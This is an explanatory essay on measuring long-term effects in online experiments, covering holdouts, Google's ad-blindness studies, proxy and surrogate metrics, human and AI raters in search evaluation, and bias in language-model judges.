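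Novelty can mislead in the same way, since people try a new button because it is new, and their curiosity may outlast a two-week test. Users also take time to become distrustful. Ana may click on ten plumber teasers before she stops believing exciting titles, and she will then skip some good videos too. A short test can also reject a good change, as it probably would have rejected YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos.

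A team can wait for the long-term result, or it can look for a short-term metric that predicts it.

### What a holdout costs

Teams that wait for long-term results usually run a holdout, a group of users who stay on an older version for months so that the team can measure the cumulative effect of its changes. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, explains that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests and keep a group of users out of all of them for this purpose. Collis used Facebook's group as a nine-year experiment on adverts. The Facebook test that removed penalties for clickbait ran for two years. Spotify's holdouts are often much shorter. Schultzberg, in *When Proxy Metrics Break*, describes releasing a change to 90% of users and keeping the other 10% on the old version for several weeks, which is long enough to measure, say, six-week retention.

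A small holdout gives imprecise estimates. If Marlow held back 1% of its users, it could reliably detect a difference of about 1.4% in a day's viewing, or 7% in satisfaction if 1% of users answer the survey. That would be enough to detect the 9% loss of satisfaction from thirty small changes described earlier, but not to identify which changes caused it. Holding back 10% would lower these thresholds to about 0.5% and 2.4%, but a million people would then go without every improvement. Engineers also have to keep the old version running properly, or the new version will look better than it is.

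People who leave can distort the comparison too. Suppose 500 people watch 10 minutes a day and another 500 watch 70, for an average of 40. If a change drives away 100 of the light viewers, the average of those who remain rises to about 43 minutes, although total viewing falls by 2.5%. Marlow should count the people who left as watching zero minutes. It can't correct as easily for how creators respond to the change. They make videos to suit the formula that most users have, and people in the holdout see those videos as well, so the comparison misses part of the change's effect.

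### How Google measured ad blindness

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether people learn to ignore adverts after seeing too many poor ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this ads blindness and the opposite, a growing willingness to click, ads sightedness. This learning was hard to measure because showing more adverts also has an immediate effect on clicks. That effect shifts with the season and with other system updates, and even small shifts can hide what people have learned. The team tried to correct for these shifts with statistical models and found it basically impossible.

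Google solved this problem by showing both groups the same version after several months of an ordinary A/B test. Any difference that remained had to come from what the groups had seen during the test. The team calls this stage a post-period. The team also ran a similar comparison before the test to check that the groups started out alike.

A post-period produces no results until the test ends, so Google added another group that it picked anew each day. Google identified users by cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser. Each day it drew some cookies at random from a large pool that normally saw version A and showed them version B for that day only. In the invented results below, B shows more adverts.

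| Group | Version before today | Version today | Advert clicks per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A | 100 |
| New each day | A | B | 105 |
| Fixed for three months | B | B | 97 |

The immediate effect of B is a 5% rise in clicks. The last two groups see the same adverts today, so the difference between 105 and 97, a fall of about 7.6%, comes from what people learned over three months of B. If a holiday makes everyone click 20% more, both numbers rise but the percentage difference is still 7.6%.

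Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number of adverts or the way Google ranked them. In each case people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, roughly following a curve of the form

learned effect after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt)),

where L is the final effect and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. If k were 1/60, a two-week test would capture only 21% of the final effect and a three-month test 78%.

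The team then built models to predict the learned effect from the quality of the adverts, so it didn't need a three-month study for every change. Google used these models in a long-term overall evaluation criterion. In 2011 it also changed its advert auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. The learned effects were strong on smartphones, where Google cut the number of adverts by about half over two years. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, explains why showing fewer adverts can earn more. A search engine has to fill extra spaces with worse adverts, and people then look at all adverts less.

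Hohnhold and colleagues were often asked whether their results arose because cookies that survive for three months may belong to unusual users. They reply that advert quality reliably predicted the learned effect, which would be unlikely if the effect came from unusual cookies. This is a good answer, and the comparison itself is convincing. The evidence for the prediction models is weaker because each data point took about three months to collect, so there were few of them, and they didn't cover changes to the page's design. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut in mobile adverts benefited both users and the business, but their studies measured users' willingness to click on adverts, which is only a proxy for how well a search engine serves them.

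Other companies have studied the same question. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to track how members' behaviour changes over time when the feed shows them different adverts.

### When a metric can replace an outcome

A surrogate is a short-term metric that a team uses to predict a change's effect on a long-term outcome. It is fully reliable only if the change affects the outcome solely through the metric. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, a paper from Netflix, express this with a linear model:

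effect on outcome = β × effect on metric + direct effect.

β is how much the outcome rises when the metric rises by one unit. The direct effect is everything the change does to the outcome by other routes, and for a perfect surrogate it is zero.

A strong correlation between the metric and the outcome doesn't show that the direct effect is zero. Suppose half of Marlow's users are keen and half are casual, and the team releases a change that makes titles more sensational.

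| Users | Clicks a day, before | Still active next month, before | Clicks a day, after | Still active next month, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 20 | 90% | 22 | 88% |
| Casual | 5 | 50% | 7 | 48% |
| Average | 12.5 | 70% | 14.5 | 68% |

Before the change, people who click more are more likely to stay, by about 2.7 percentage points for each extra click. An analyst who relied on this would expect two more clicks to raise retention by 5.3 points, but retention falls by 2 points. Keen users click a lot and stay because they like Marlow, and tricking someone into clicking doesn't make them keen. The analyst wouldn't find the mistake in the logs afterwards either, because keen users still click more and stay longer than casual ones.

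The same caution applies to metrics that seem healthier than clicks. Some platforms use the diversity of what people watch or read as a proxy for how often they will visit in the long run, as Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) note in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. People with varied tastes may well visit more often, but that alone doesn't show that recommending varied videos to someone with narrow tastes will make them visit more often.

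Schultzberg describes such a failure at Spotify. Liking a song suggests that someone means to listen to it again, so likes can predict retention. If a team enlarges or animates the like button, likes rise for a different reason. Schultzberg has seen changes raise a proxy by 20% while the long-term metric barely moved. He says the relationship may also level off once someone has liked hundreds of songs, or even reverse if people return to a library full of songs they don't much care for. He is recalling his work as a practitioner and gives no data, but his account fits the formula above, as does the earlier example of a large box asking for comments.

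Forecasts of a customer's lifetime value can hide the same problem. If the forecast depends heavily on likes, a team that raises likes by 15% will raise its users' predicted value, whether or not they stay any longer.

Surrogates work reasonably well in some settings. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites an evaluation of 200 A/B tests at Netflix that used the first 14 days of each test to predict results at 63 days. The predictions were consistent with the later results 95% of the time. But of the changes that would have qualified for approval based on the predictions, only 79% would also have qualified based on the 63-day results. Sixty-three days is also a short period for measuring subscriber loss.

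### Learning from past experiments

Comparing users can mislead, so companies also compare past experiments. If changes that raised a metric usually also raised the long-term outcome, the metric is a better candidate than one that only correlates with the outcome across users.

Dmitriev and Wu score Bing's metrics against more than 100 experiments that experts had labelled as good or bad for users. Their main score is

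label agreement = significant results that match the label / all experiments.

A metric scores well if it agrees with the labels and moves often enough to be informative. Among the common metrics compared, the click rate on web results scored highest, and sessions per user, which rarely moves in a short test, scored lowest. Ad clicks agreed with the labels only when an increase was counted as bad, as the Bing bug would suggest.

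Small changes to a metric can greatly improve it. Bing measured how quickly people clicked on a result, then tried counting only clicks followed by at least 30 seconds away from the search engine. The new metric was nearly twice as sensitive and agreed with three times as many labels, with no more disagreements. When the two metrics moved significantly in opposite directions, the new one was right. Changing the threshold to 15 or 60 seconds made little difference.

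However, the simple score doesn't penalize wrong answers. Suppose that in 100 labelled tests at Marlow, clicks are right in 22 and wrong in 18, while survey satisfaction is right in 15 and never wrong. Clicks would score higher, at 22% to 15%, even though their answers are little better than a coin toss. Dmitriev and Wu also define a version that subtracts wrong answers, but they mostly use the simple one, arguing that analysts can usually spot the errors from other metrics. That argument is reasonable for a team with hundreds of metrics, but using the simple score is risky for a team that picks only one.

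In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) studied the same trade-off at Google by comparing 70 metrics from over 300 experiments on a large recommender. Metrics that moved more often tended to be less closely related to the "north star", the long-term metric a company most wants to improve. In this study, the north star was the number of daily active users, averaged over the last seven days of 30-day tests.

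Zito and colleagues try many weighted averages of several metrics and keep those that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weighting improves either sensitivity or correlation with the north star without worsening the other. They then choose one of these as the proxy. In more than 500 later experiments, their proxy gave a significant result 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star did. When the long-term north star had moved significantly, the proxy had detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. It never gave a significant result in the wrong direction in these tests, and did so in under 1% of experiments in their other analyses.

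This is strong evidence that the proxy predicts daily active users at the end of a month, because the test used experiments run after the ones used to build the proxy. It is much weaker evidence about daily active users after a year, or about whether those users value their visits. Zito and colleagues also advise teams to try a larger or longer test before building a proxy, or to restrict the analysis to people affected by the change, since any of these might let them use the north star directly.

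### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the test

Tripuraneni and colleagues combine the two requirements in one formula. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the north star:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal).

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the north star. Signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies across experiments, and noise is the variance of the measurement error within an experiment. Noise is inversely proportional to the number of users.

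Suppose days active has r = 0.9 on Marlow, but in a test on one million users its noise is eight times its signal. A count of completed videos has r = 0.5, with noise equal to its signal.

| Users in the test | Quality of days active | Quality of completed videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 10 million | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Marlow should use completed videos in the smaller test and days active in the larger one. A team can also combine several metrics and choose the weights that maximise quality. This is mathematically the same as choosing the mix of investments with the highest return relative to risk, so two metrics that always move together don't both get a large weight.

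Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 tests of an industrial recommender, using three metrics chosen by experts. On experiments not used for fitting, their combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single metric. These gains are modest. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a quality of 0.302 means that the proxy gets the direction of the effect right about 60% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier method. Those percentages include many tests where the effect is too small to matter, and a team that acts only on clear results will do better. Still, the 60% figure is a reason not to treat even the best available proxy as if it were the north star.

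A team can also keep using its noisy estimate of the north star metric alongside the proxies. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) analyses how to combine them, assuming normally distributed effects, and reports that its main conclusions also held in simulations with heavier-tailed effects.

### Noise that looks like agreement

Past experiments can exaggerate how well a proxy works because the proxy and the long-term metric are measured on the same people. Random assignment will sometimes put slightly more of the keen users in one group. That group will then click more and stay longer, even if the change did nothing. Across many experiments, the measured effects on the two metrics will therefore seem to rise and fall together.

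Bibaut and colleagues write this as

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance across users,

where n is the number of users in each experiment, split equally between two versions. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

Suppose Marlow's past changes to titles often raised clicks and lowered retention, so the true covariance is −1 on some scale. If the last term is +3 for tests on one million users, the measured covariance is +2, and clicks look like a good proxy. In tests on 15 million users, the last term shrinks to 0.2 and the measured covariance is −0.8. Running more tests of the smaller size wouldn't correct the error, because the team would only get a more precise estimate of +2.

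Noise can make a metric seem much more strongly correlated with the north star than it is. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that, for many metrics in their data, the noise had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the north star. They also construct an example in which the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2. If the noise has twice the variance of those effects and a correlation of 0.7, the measured effects would have a correlation of about 0.53.

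Netflix corrects for this by estimating the covariance across users, which is easy with millions of them, and subtracting the last term. Bibaut and colleagues examined 96 comparisons at Netflix between a new version and an old one. The apparent effect of a short-term metric on a long-term one was about 50% larger with one million users from each experiment than with 15 million. The correction reduced the error in the covariance by about 63% in the median case. They measured that error against their own corrected figures from the full data, so the test shows that the method gives similar answers with less data, but it is only indirect evidence that those answers are right. The larger apparent effect in smaller samples doesn't depend on the correction and is good evidence that the problem exists.

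Subtracting the noise doesn't make the metric a perfect surrogate. If changes also affect the outcome in ways that don't involve the metric, β measures only the effect that occurs through the metric, and it does so correctly only if the other effects are unrelated to the effect on the metric. Clickbait breaks this condition, since the most misleading titles probably get the most clicks and do the most harm.

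### Users for whom a proxy misleads

A proxy might work for most people and fail for some. Amudala gives the example of watch time, which might predict retention for new users but signal fatigue among the heaviest ones. PROXIMA is his method for finding such cases. It scores a proxy as

0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F).

C is the correlation between the proxy's effects and the long-term effects, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. F is the share of user segments in which the proxy's effect has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect.

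Amudala tested PROXIMA on 80 simulated experiments from two public datasets, one on advertising and one on short videos. He reports that the best proxies led to the same decision as the true long-term outcome 98.4% of the time on average. But judged by the long-term outcome, releasing the change was the right decision in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video ones, and the best proxies led to release in all 80. Releasing every change without looking at any data would have scored the same. Choosing proxies by simple correlation also gave the same ones as PROXIMA.

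Amudala made the 50 advertising experiments by randomly dividing one large trial, so they all tested the same treatment. Their true effects should be nearly identical, so the correlation of 0.42 between the measured effects probably comes mostly from the shared noise that Netflix tries to remove.

PROXIMA's definition of a misleading segment is also questionable, because it compares the sign of the proxy's effect in that segment with the sign of the long-term effect across all users. Suppose a change raises watch time for everyone and retention overall, but drives away the heaviest viewers. PROXIMA wouldn't flag that segment, because its watch time and overall retention both rose, even though PROXIMA was meant to catch this kind of failure. Comparing each segment's watch time with its own retention would catch it, given enough users. Looking for segments where a proxy fails is a good idea,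 but these results don't show that PROXIMA finds them.

### Testing whether the proxy causes retention

The most direct way to check a proxy is to change it for some people and measure the effect on the outcome. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, did this on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese service that recommends job seekers to recruiters. People with few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while extra matches made little difference to people who already had several. The service had been ranking people by their chance of a match, which gave most of the attention to those who benefited least from it.

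The new version raised the scores of people who had received fewer than three recent messages from recruiters and who had a reasonable chance of a match. The boost was β × γⁿ, where n is the number of times a person had already appeared near the top of recruiters' lists, and γ makes the boost shrink each time. The test ran for four weeks in November and December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The odds of a job seeker leaving were 4.3% lower with the new version (p = 0.128). The 95% confidence interval ran from about 10% lower to 1% higher, so the new version might have had no effect.

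Ute and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive. If the true effect is as large as their estimate, they would need roughly 3.4 times as much data to detect it reliably. Recruiters from both groups also saw many of the same job seekers, which probably made the difference look smaller. The difference went in the same direction among job seekers whom only one group had seen, but that sample was smaller and its result wasn't significant either.

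Retention is an awkward goal for a job service. The experiment counted people as having left if they didn't log in during the four weeks, but someone who has just found a job may have no reason to log in. Marlow has a milder version of this problem because people may keep returning out of habit, so it should survey the people in its holdout as well as count how many return.

### How often to recheck a proxy

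Google's team refits its proxy every five or six months. Zito and colleagues also recommend a long-term holdout covering all changes released based on the same proxy, which would show whether their gains were real. No study here compares different refitting intervals, so Google's may not suit other companies. A company that runs 20 tests a year would have little new data after six months, while one that runs thousands could check its proxy more often.

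All of these methods assume that the next experiment will resemble the past ones, including in the kind of change it tests. If Marlow learned from ranking changes that likes predict retention, it shouldn't use likes to judge a bigger like button, even if it refitted the proxy last week. A team should also recheck a metric that has become part of the ranking formula before relying on it in another test, because Goodhart's law then applies to it. Adding the metric may still help users. Zito and colleagues report that Google added several metrics it had left out of the final proxy directly to its machine-learning systems, and that the resulting releases improved long-term user experience.

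## Human and AI raters as a second measure of quality

Most of these proxies come from records of what users did, but some good results leave no record. Paul Haahr, a senior engineer on Google's ranking team, gave an example in a 2016 talk, which Sugarrae's *A Call for a Search Discussion* covers in detailed notes. Two web pages answer a query, but only the second has its answer in the short extract that Google shows under the link. People click on the first page when it is on top, but when the second is on top, many read the answer in the extract and leave without clicking. An A/B test then records fewer clicks for the better order, and its click data don't distinguish these people from others who left because they found nothing.

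Raters can judge results by reading them, which is one reason Google pays people to do so. Ratings are a useful check on clicks because the two measures are mostly wrong for different reasons. Raters score results that users rarely scroll down to, and they read the page behind a sensational title before scoring it. If a change raises clicks but lowers ratings, the team has good reason to look for clickbait.

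### How ratings become a score

*AIRS* (Jagnik, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers, describes how Google uses human raters to evaluate a proposed change to search. Google samples queries from real traffic or writes some for a particular purpose. It runs each query through the search system with and without the change, and software picks out the differences. Raters then score the results using guidelines of more than 180 pages. For page quality, they research the website's reputation and its creators' expertise, then rate the page from −1 (very bad) to 3 (very good). Google normally averages the ratings of several people.

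Three formulas turn the ratings into one number:

score for a query = Σ position weight × page rating

change for a query = new score − old score

total change = Σ query weight × change for that query.

Results nearer the top get higher position weights. The paper doesn't give their values, but Haahr said that in Google's metrics the second position counts half as much as the first, and the third one-third as much. The query weights correct for sampling, so a type of query that is more common in the sample than in real traffic counts for less.

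Here is an invented example with two queries and three results for each.

| Query | Old ratings, in order | New ratings, in order | Old score | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fix dripping tap" | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3.17 | 4.17 | +1.00 |
| "boiler fault codes" | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, −1 | 3.33 | 2.67 | −0.67 |

For the tap query, the new system swaps the top two pages, which raises the score from 1 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 + 1/3 × 2, or 3.17, to 4.17. For the boiler query, it replaces the third page with a very bad one, which lowers the score by 0.67. If the tap query represents 80% of real searches and the boiler query 20%, the total change is 0.8 × 1.00 − 0.2 × 0.67 = +0.67. With the shares reversed, the total is −0.33, and the same ratings favor the old system.

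Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in October 2023 that such tests are quick because nearly all the pages already have ratings from earlier experiments. Most changes affect only a few results. In the example above, the new system needs six ratings and five already exist. Google had about 16,000 raters around the world, and a standard set might contain 15,000 queries. Because the tests are quick, engineers can try ideas with little or no approval, and a chart at the trial showed 616,386 experiments of this kind. Google also runs side-by-side tests, in which raters see the old and new results together and choose the better set. It runs far fewer of these because people have to judge every pair afresh.

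The method is sensitive as well as quick. Both systems answer the same queries, so any query whose results stay the same adds zero to the difference in scores. Suppose a change affects one query in ten, and the score changes for those queries have a standard deviation of 1. With 15,000 equally weighted queries, the average change across all queries has a standard error of about 0.0026. By the 2.8 rule used earlier for A/B tests, Google could reliably detect an average change of about 0.007 points across all queries, or about 0.07 points per affected query.

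But a larger sample reduces only random error. If most raters make the same mistake, the test will measure that mistake very precisely.

### The fertilizer map

Haahr illustrated this with the query "texas farm fertilizer". Someone who types it is looking for a brand of fertilizer that home improvement stores sell, so hardly anyone wants to visit the manufacturer's headquarters. Google nevertheless put three local results at the top, with a map showing the way to the headquarters. On average, raters scored this close to "highly meets", the second-best of five relevance grades.

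Live experiments exposed the mistake, according to Bruce Clay's *How Google Works* (2016), another account of the talk. The mistake was part of a pattern. Collins (2016) reports in *How Google Works* that in a series of experiments that showed maps more often, raters approved of the maps, but the maps did badly in live search. Google responded by adding examples to the guidelines to tell raters that a map is a bad result if the user probably won't visit the place, as with a radio station, a newspaper or a lottery office.

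As with Bing's "mahjong" query, users' behaviour revealed an error in the ratings. Such an error is fairly easy to correct once someone notices it, because one new instruction can change how thousands of raters judge results. Google would also have to replace the stored ratings of similar maps, or new experiments would repeat the error.

Instructions can't make up for everything raters don't know. According to an internal Google presentation shown at the trial, users may have years of experience with a topic, while raters have a few minutes to grasp it. The government's lawyer gave the example of someone who already knows something about hanging a 500-pound picture. Nayak replied that raters stand in for the typical user, who has probably never done it. His answer is reasonable for common queries, but less so for specialist ones. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023),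 the slides of an expert witness for the government, quotes other Google documents as saying that raters may not understand technical queries, can't accurately judge popularity and sometimes undervalue fresh results. In such cases, clicks may be better evidence.

### How content farms raised the relevance score

Raters can also judge correctly and still mislead a company if it asks them the wrong question. Google discovered this with content farms, websites that mass-produce cheap articles on whatever people search for and make money from the adverts beside them. The engineer Hyung-Jin Kim recalled that farms paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic, according to the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), published notes of his conversation with an expert in the antitrust case. If adverts earn $5 per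 thousand visits, a 50-cent article recovers its cost after 100 visits.

One of Google's signals, called Anchor, helped the farms. It scored a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, according to notes of the same expert's call with Nayak, which the U.S. Department of Justice also published. Advertisers built large websites full of useless content to attract search traffic and show adverts, and a large website can supply many links of its own.

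Haahr explained that the relevance ratings in Google's evaluation kept going up from 2009 to 2011, even though the company was receiving many complaints about low-quality content. (Collins's account of the talk gives 2008 as the start, which fits Kim's recollection that he founded Google's page quality team 17 years before the 2025 call.) One of Haahr's slides showed a headline from the magazine Salon about a "crappy content farm" gaming Google News.

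Raters were judging whether a page answered the query, and content farms wrote their articles to match queries. For the search "how to fix a dripping tap", raters might give a farm's article with exactly that title 3.5 out of 4 for relevance, and a plumber's broader guide to taps only 3. An engineer who moves the farm's article above the guide then appears to have improved search. If the farm's article would get 0 for quality and the guide 3, the change has put a much worse page first, but the relevance score doesn't include quality. The more queries the farms cover, the more of these apparent improvements engineers can find. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute left out of the metric gets worse in the same way.

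Google therefore made quality a separate metric. Raters now use one slider for how well a result meets the user's needs and another for page quality, which depends on expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. A signal that demoted content farms would probably have failed a test based on relevance alone, because it moved down pages that were rated highly for relevance. With a separate quality score, engineers could show the benefit of demoting those pages.

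Google also announced a ranking change to push down sites that copied content or added little value. Labnol's *Google Farmer Update*, a post on a technology blog, quotes the announcement and complains that the change treated the blog as a content farm. Quality signals also produce errors, which may demote publishers that did nothing wrong.

The engineers gave these accounts years later, and none of them includes the ratings. Still, Haahr, Kim and Nayak describe the same problem, and Haahr was admitting a failure to an audience of search marketers. Google learned of the problem from complaints, while the scores were rising. People who complain are a poor sample of users, but they can raise something nobody has thought to measure. According to the notes of the 2025 call, Kim said that page quality was still what people complained about most, and that AI was making it worse.

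### Ratings as a target

Haahr said the main aim of Google's ranking work was to move results with good ratings up and those with bad ratings down. That makes the ratings a target, so Goodhart's law applies to them as it does to clicks.

Publishers can also tailor their pages to the ratings, because Google publishes the guidelines its raters use. Search Engine Land's *Why information satisfaction is key to Google’s ranking algorithms*, an opinion piece by a former Google employee, advises businesses to use them to assess their own pages. Some publishers may hire real experts while others invent expert biographies, and a rater with only a few minutes may not notice the difference.

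Google's models also learn from the ratings directly. Nayak confirmed that raters' scores make up IS (information satisfaction), Google's main measure of search quality. He also confirmed that two of Google's deep-learning ranking models, RankBrain and RankEmbed BERT, are trained on queries and clicks and then fine-tuned on IS data. Oard lists six ranking components that learn from ratings in some way, including one built mainly on clicks.

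This training became part of a dispute about how much Google benefits from its store of user data. Edward Fox, an expert witness for Google, compared two versions of the search engine, one of which had six components retrained with less user data. Their IS scores for the top five positions differed by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117. The gap between Google and Bing was 3.924 points. By this measure, the extra data explained only about 3% of Google's lead. By comparison, Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point.

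Oard objected that the measured gap was too large, because Google trains its ranking on IS ratings and Bing doesn't. He called this "teaching to the test". Suppose two search engines each answer 100 queries, and for ten of them raters prefer a result that users don't want, as with the fertilizer map. Both engines do well on 70 of the other 90. On the ten where raters and users disagree, the engine trained on ratings shows what raters prefer, and its rival shows what users want. Raters would count 80 good answers from the first engine and 70 from the second, and users would count the reverse. Testing on new queries wouldn't help, because raters would make the same kind of mistake.

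Where raters and users agree, however, training on ratings improves the search engine. The strength of Oard's objection therefore depends on how often they disagree, and his public slides include no estimate of this. Even if half the gap with Bing weren't real, the share that Fox's experiment attributes to user data would rise only from about 3% to 6%. Oard also argued that the experiment left out many benefits of user data, such as its use in spelling correction, search features and engineers' work.

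He also made more specific criticisms of the measured gap. Google's raters judged results as they would appear on a phone, but according to an internal document from 2020, "On Desktop, Google is comparable to Bing". According to another document from that year, one way of collecting Bing's results had left out the user's location, which matters for local searches such as one for a plumber. The omission made Google look much better.

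Nayak accepted that a system with a high IS score might not be better for users. But he said that, in aggregate, IS seemed to correlate well with how helpful users found the results. He cited experiments in which people liked changes that raised IS and used search more. More searching isn't conclusive by itself, as the Bing bug showed, so the claim depends on how the experiments separated satisfied users from frustrated ones.

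He also had evidence of Google's lead that didn't depend on raters. Earlier the same day, he testified that Google had taken a large, representative sample of queries and checked whether each search engine's index contained the other's results (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). Google's index contained most of Bing's results, while Bing's lacked a meaningful share of Google's, especially for rare queries. A search engine can't show a page it hasn't indexed, so Google probably was better, at least on rare queries. But this evidence doesn't show how much better, and Google's own metric could still have exaggerated the lead.

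### Google's autoraters

Human ratings are expensive and take several days, and Google now needs more of them to evaluate its AI-written answers. Since 2023, it has built autoraters, models that judge results as a human rater would. The one for page quality is a Gemini model that Google fine-tuned on human ratings. It reads the query, the text shown in the search results and the content of the linked page. The training puts extra weight on the two ends of the scale, where a model trained without that weighting did badly.

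According to Jagnik and colleagues, a few hundred large experiments use this autorater each day, generating over 100 million requests for page quality ratings. If a person spent three minutes on each, 16,000 raters working around the clock would need about 13 days to complete one day's requests. Google reduces the work by reusing ratings for up to 90 days. For one of its main autoraters, stored ratings met about 40% of requests over eight days in October 2025. The metric based on that autorater is often ready within 30 minutes.

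Jagnik and colleagues report that the page quality autorater performs as well as an average pool of human raters but not yet as well as the best experts. Their paper is mainly about the software that runs the models and gives no figures for this comparison.

A model and a pool of people aren't interchangeable, even if they are equally accurate on average. If five people make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their average rating has a standard deviation of about 0.45. A model that misjudges a page will probably misjudge it every time, so averaging five of its ratings helps little. It will also repeat the mistake in every experiment that includes similar pages. For example, if it overrates long articles, hundreds of engineers will find that showing longer articles improves their experiments' scores.

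Google monitors its autoraters in two ways. The first collects human and AI ratings for a fixed set of queries over a long period, so engineers can see whether the two are diverging and for which queries. A fixed set can't reveal problems with new kinds of query, which are extremely common in search. The second method therefore samples queries from engineers' current experiments, based on the distribution of the AI's ratings, and sends them to human experts. Both methods can show that a model has stopped agreeing with people, but they can't detect a mistake that people also make, such as approving the fertilizer map, so Google still needs live tests.

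### Do model judges favour model-based rankers?

A model that ranks results and a model that judges them have nearly the same task, since both estimate how well a document answers a query. If they make the same mistakes, the judge will give the ranker's mistakes high scores. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind.

They used 97 queries from two public collections, from 2019 and 2020, for which human assessors had already judged passages. BM25, an older method based on matching words, found 100 passages for each query, and seven rankers based on language models reordered them. For comparison, the researchers used the assessors' labels to construct a perfect order, then made several damaged versions of it by swapping good results with bad ones. They calculated nDCG for the top ten results, first with the human labels and then with labels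 from several Gemini models. The table shows some of the scores.

| Ranking | 2019, human labels | 2019, Gemini 1.5 Pro labels | 2020, human labels | 2020, Gemini 1.5 Pro labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| RankT5, a trained language model | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| Perfect order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |
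| Perfect order with best and worst swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.776 |

The perfect order according to human labels easily beats every ranker when scored with those labels, but all seven model-based rankers beat it in both years when Gemini 1.5 Pro supplies the labels. Balog and colleagues conclude that model judges are significantly biased towards model-based rankers.

Part of the reversal follows from the design. The perfect order is perfect only according to the human labels, so any judge that disagrees with some of those labels will give it a lower score. BM25 is a fairer comparison, since it uses neither a language model nor the assessors' labels. In 2019, the Gemini ranker led BM25 by 0.241 with human labels and by 0.235 with Gemini's. In 2020, the leads were 0.216 and 0.214. Using the model judge therefore didn't widen the Gemini ranker's lead over BM25, although scores so close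 to the maximum of 1 left little room for a wider one.

The experiment does show that the judge and the rankers tend to agree with each other when both disagree with people, which makes a model judge less useful as a second measure. Google's systems might have this problem even though its autoraters are fine-tuned and the experiment's judge wasn't. If the ranking models and the autoraters both learn from human ratings, they can both learn the raters' mistakes.

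Balog and colleagues also found that model judges had trouble with small differences between rankers. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels showed no significant difference between two rankers that the human labels clearly separated (p < 0.001). They also showed a significant difference between two others in both years, where the human labels showed none. This matters in practice because engineers usually test small changes to one system. But each collection had only about 50 queries, while Google's experiments can have hundreds of thousands.

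People can also design a system to score well with a known judge. Balog and colleagues cite Clarke and Dietz, who describe an entry built for this purpose in a public evaluation. It came fifth when a model judged the entries and 28th when people did. Other researchers found that most models can label an irrelevant passage as relevant if someone inserts the query's words into it at random, a trick publishers have long used on search engines.

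The results on AI-written text are more reassuring. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 pairs of queries and passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged both versions. The rewritten passages didn't get higher grades overall. Substituting them in the perfect order changed its score from 0.883 to 0.868 for 2019 and from 0.818 to 0.825 for 2020, and neither difference was significant. This was a preliminary test with one rewriter and one judge. It also can't show how a judge would treat content farm articles written entirely by a model, which may contain nothing useful.

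Balog and colleagues recommend using model judges to make better use of human assessors' limited time, not to replace the assessors. They report that Microsoft has used language models alongside expert human labellers at Bing since late 2022. Microsoft tried several prompts and chose one whose labels agreed with feedback from real searchers. In the fertilizer example, feedback from searchers who wanted the product could have shown that the map was no use to them. Microsoft also regularly checks the model against trained assessors.

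## Keeping the ranking system open to inspection and repair

Marlow's engineers can learn from raters, surveys and A/B tests that its results are bad, but they still have to find which part of the system put the plumber teaser first and change that part without damaging the rest.

Google has long tried to design its search engine so that engineers can make such repairs. Hyung-Jin Kim explained the approach in a February 2025 call with James Allan, an expert witness in the antitrust case. According to notes that the US Department of Justice published, almost every ranking signal is "hand-crafted", so engineers can analyse and adjust it. Google prefers such signals because "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". Kim named two exceptions, the machine-learning models RankBrain and DeepRank.

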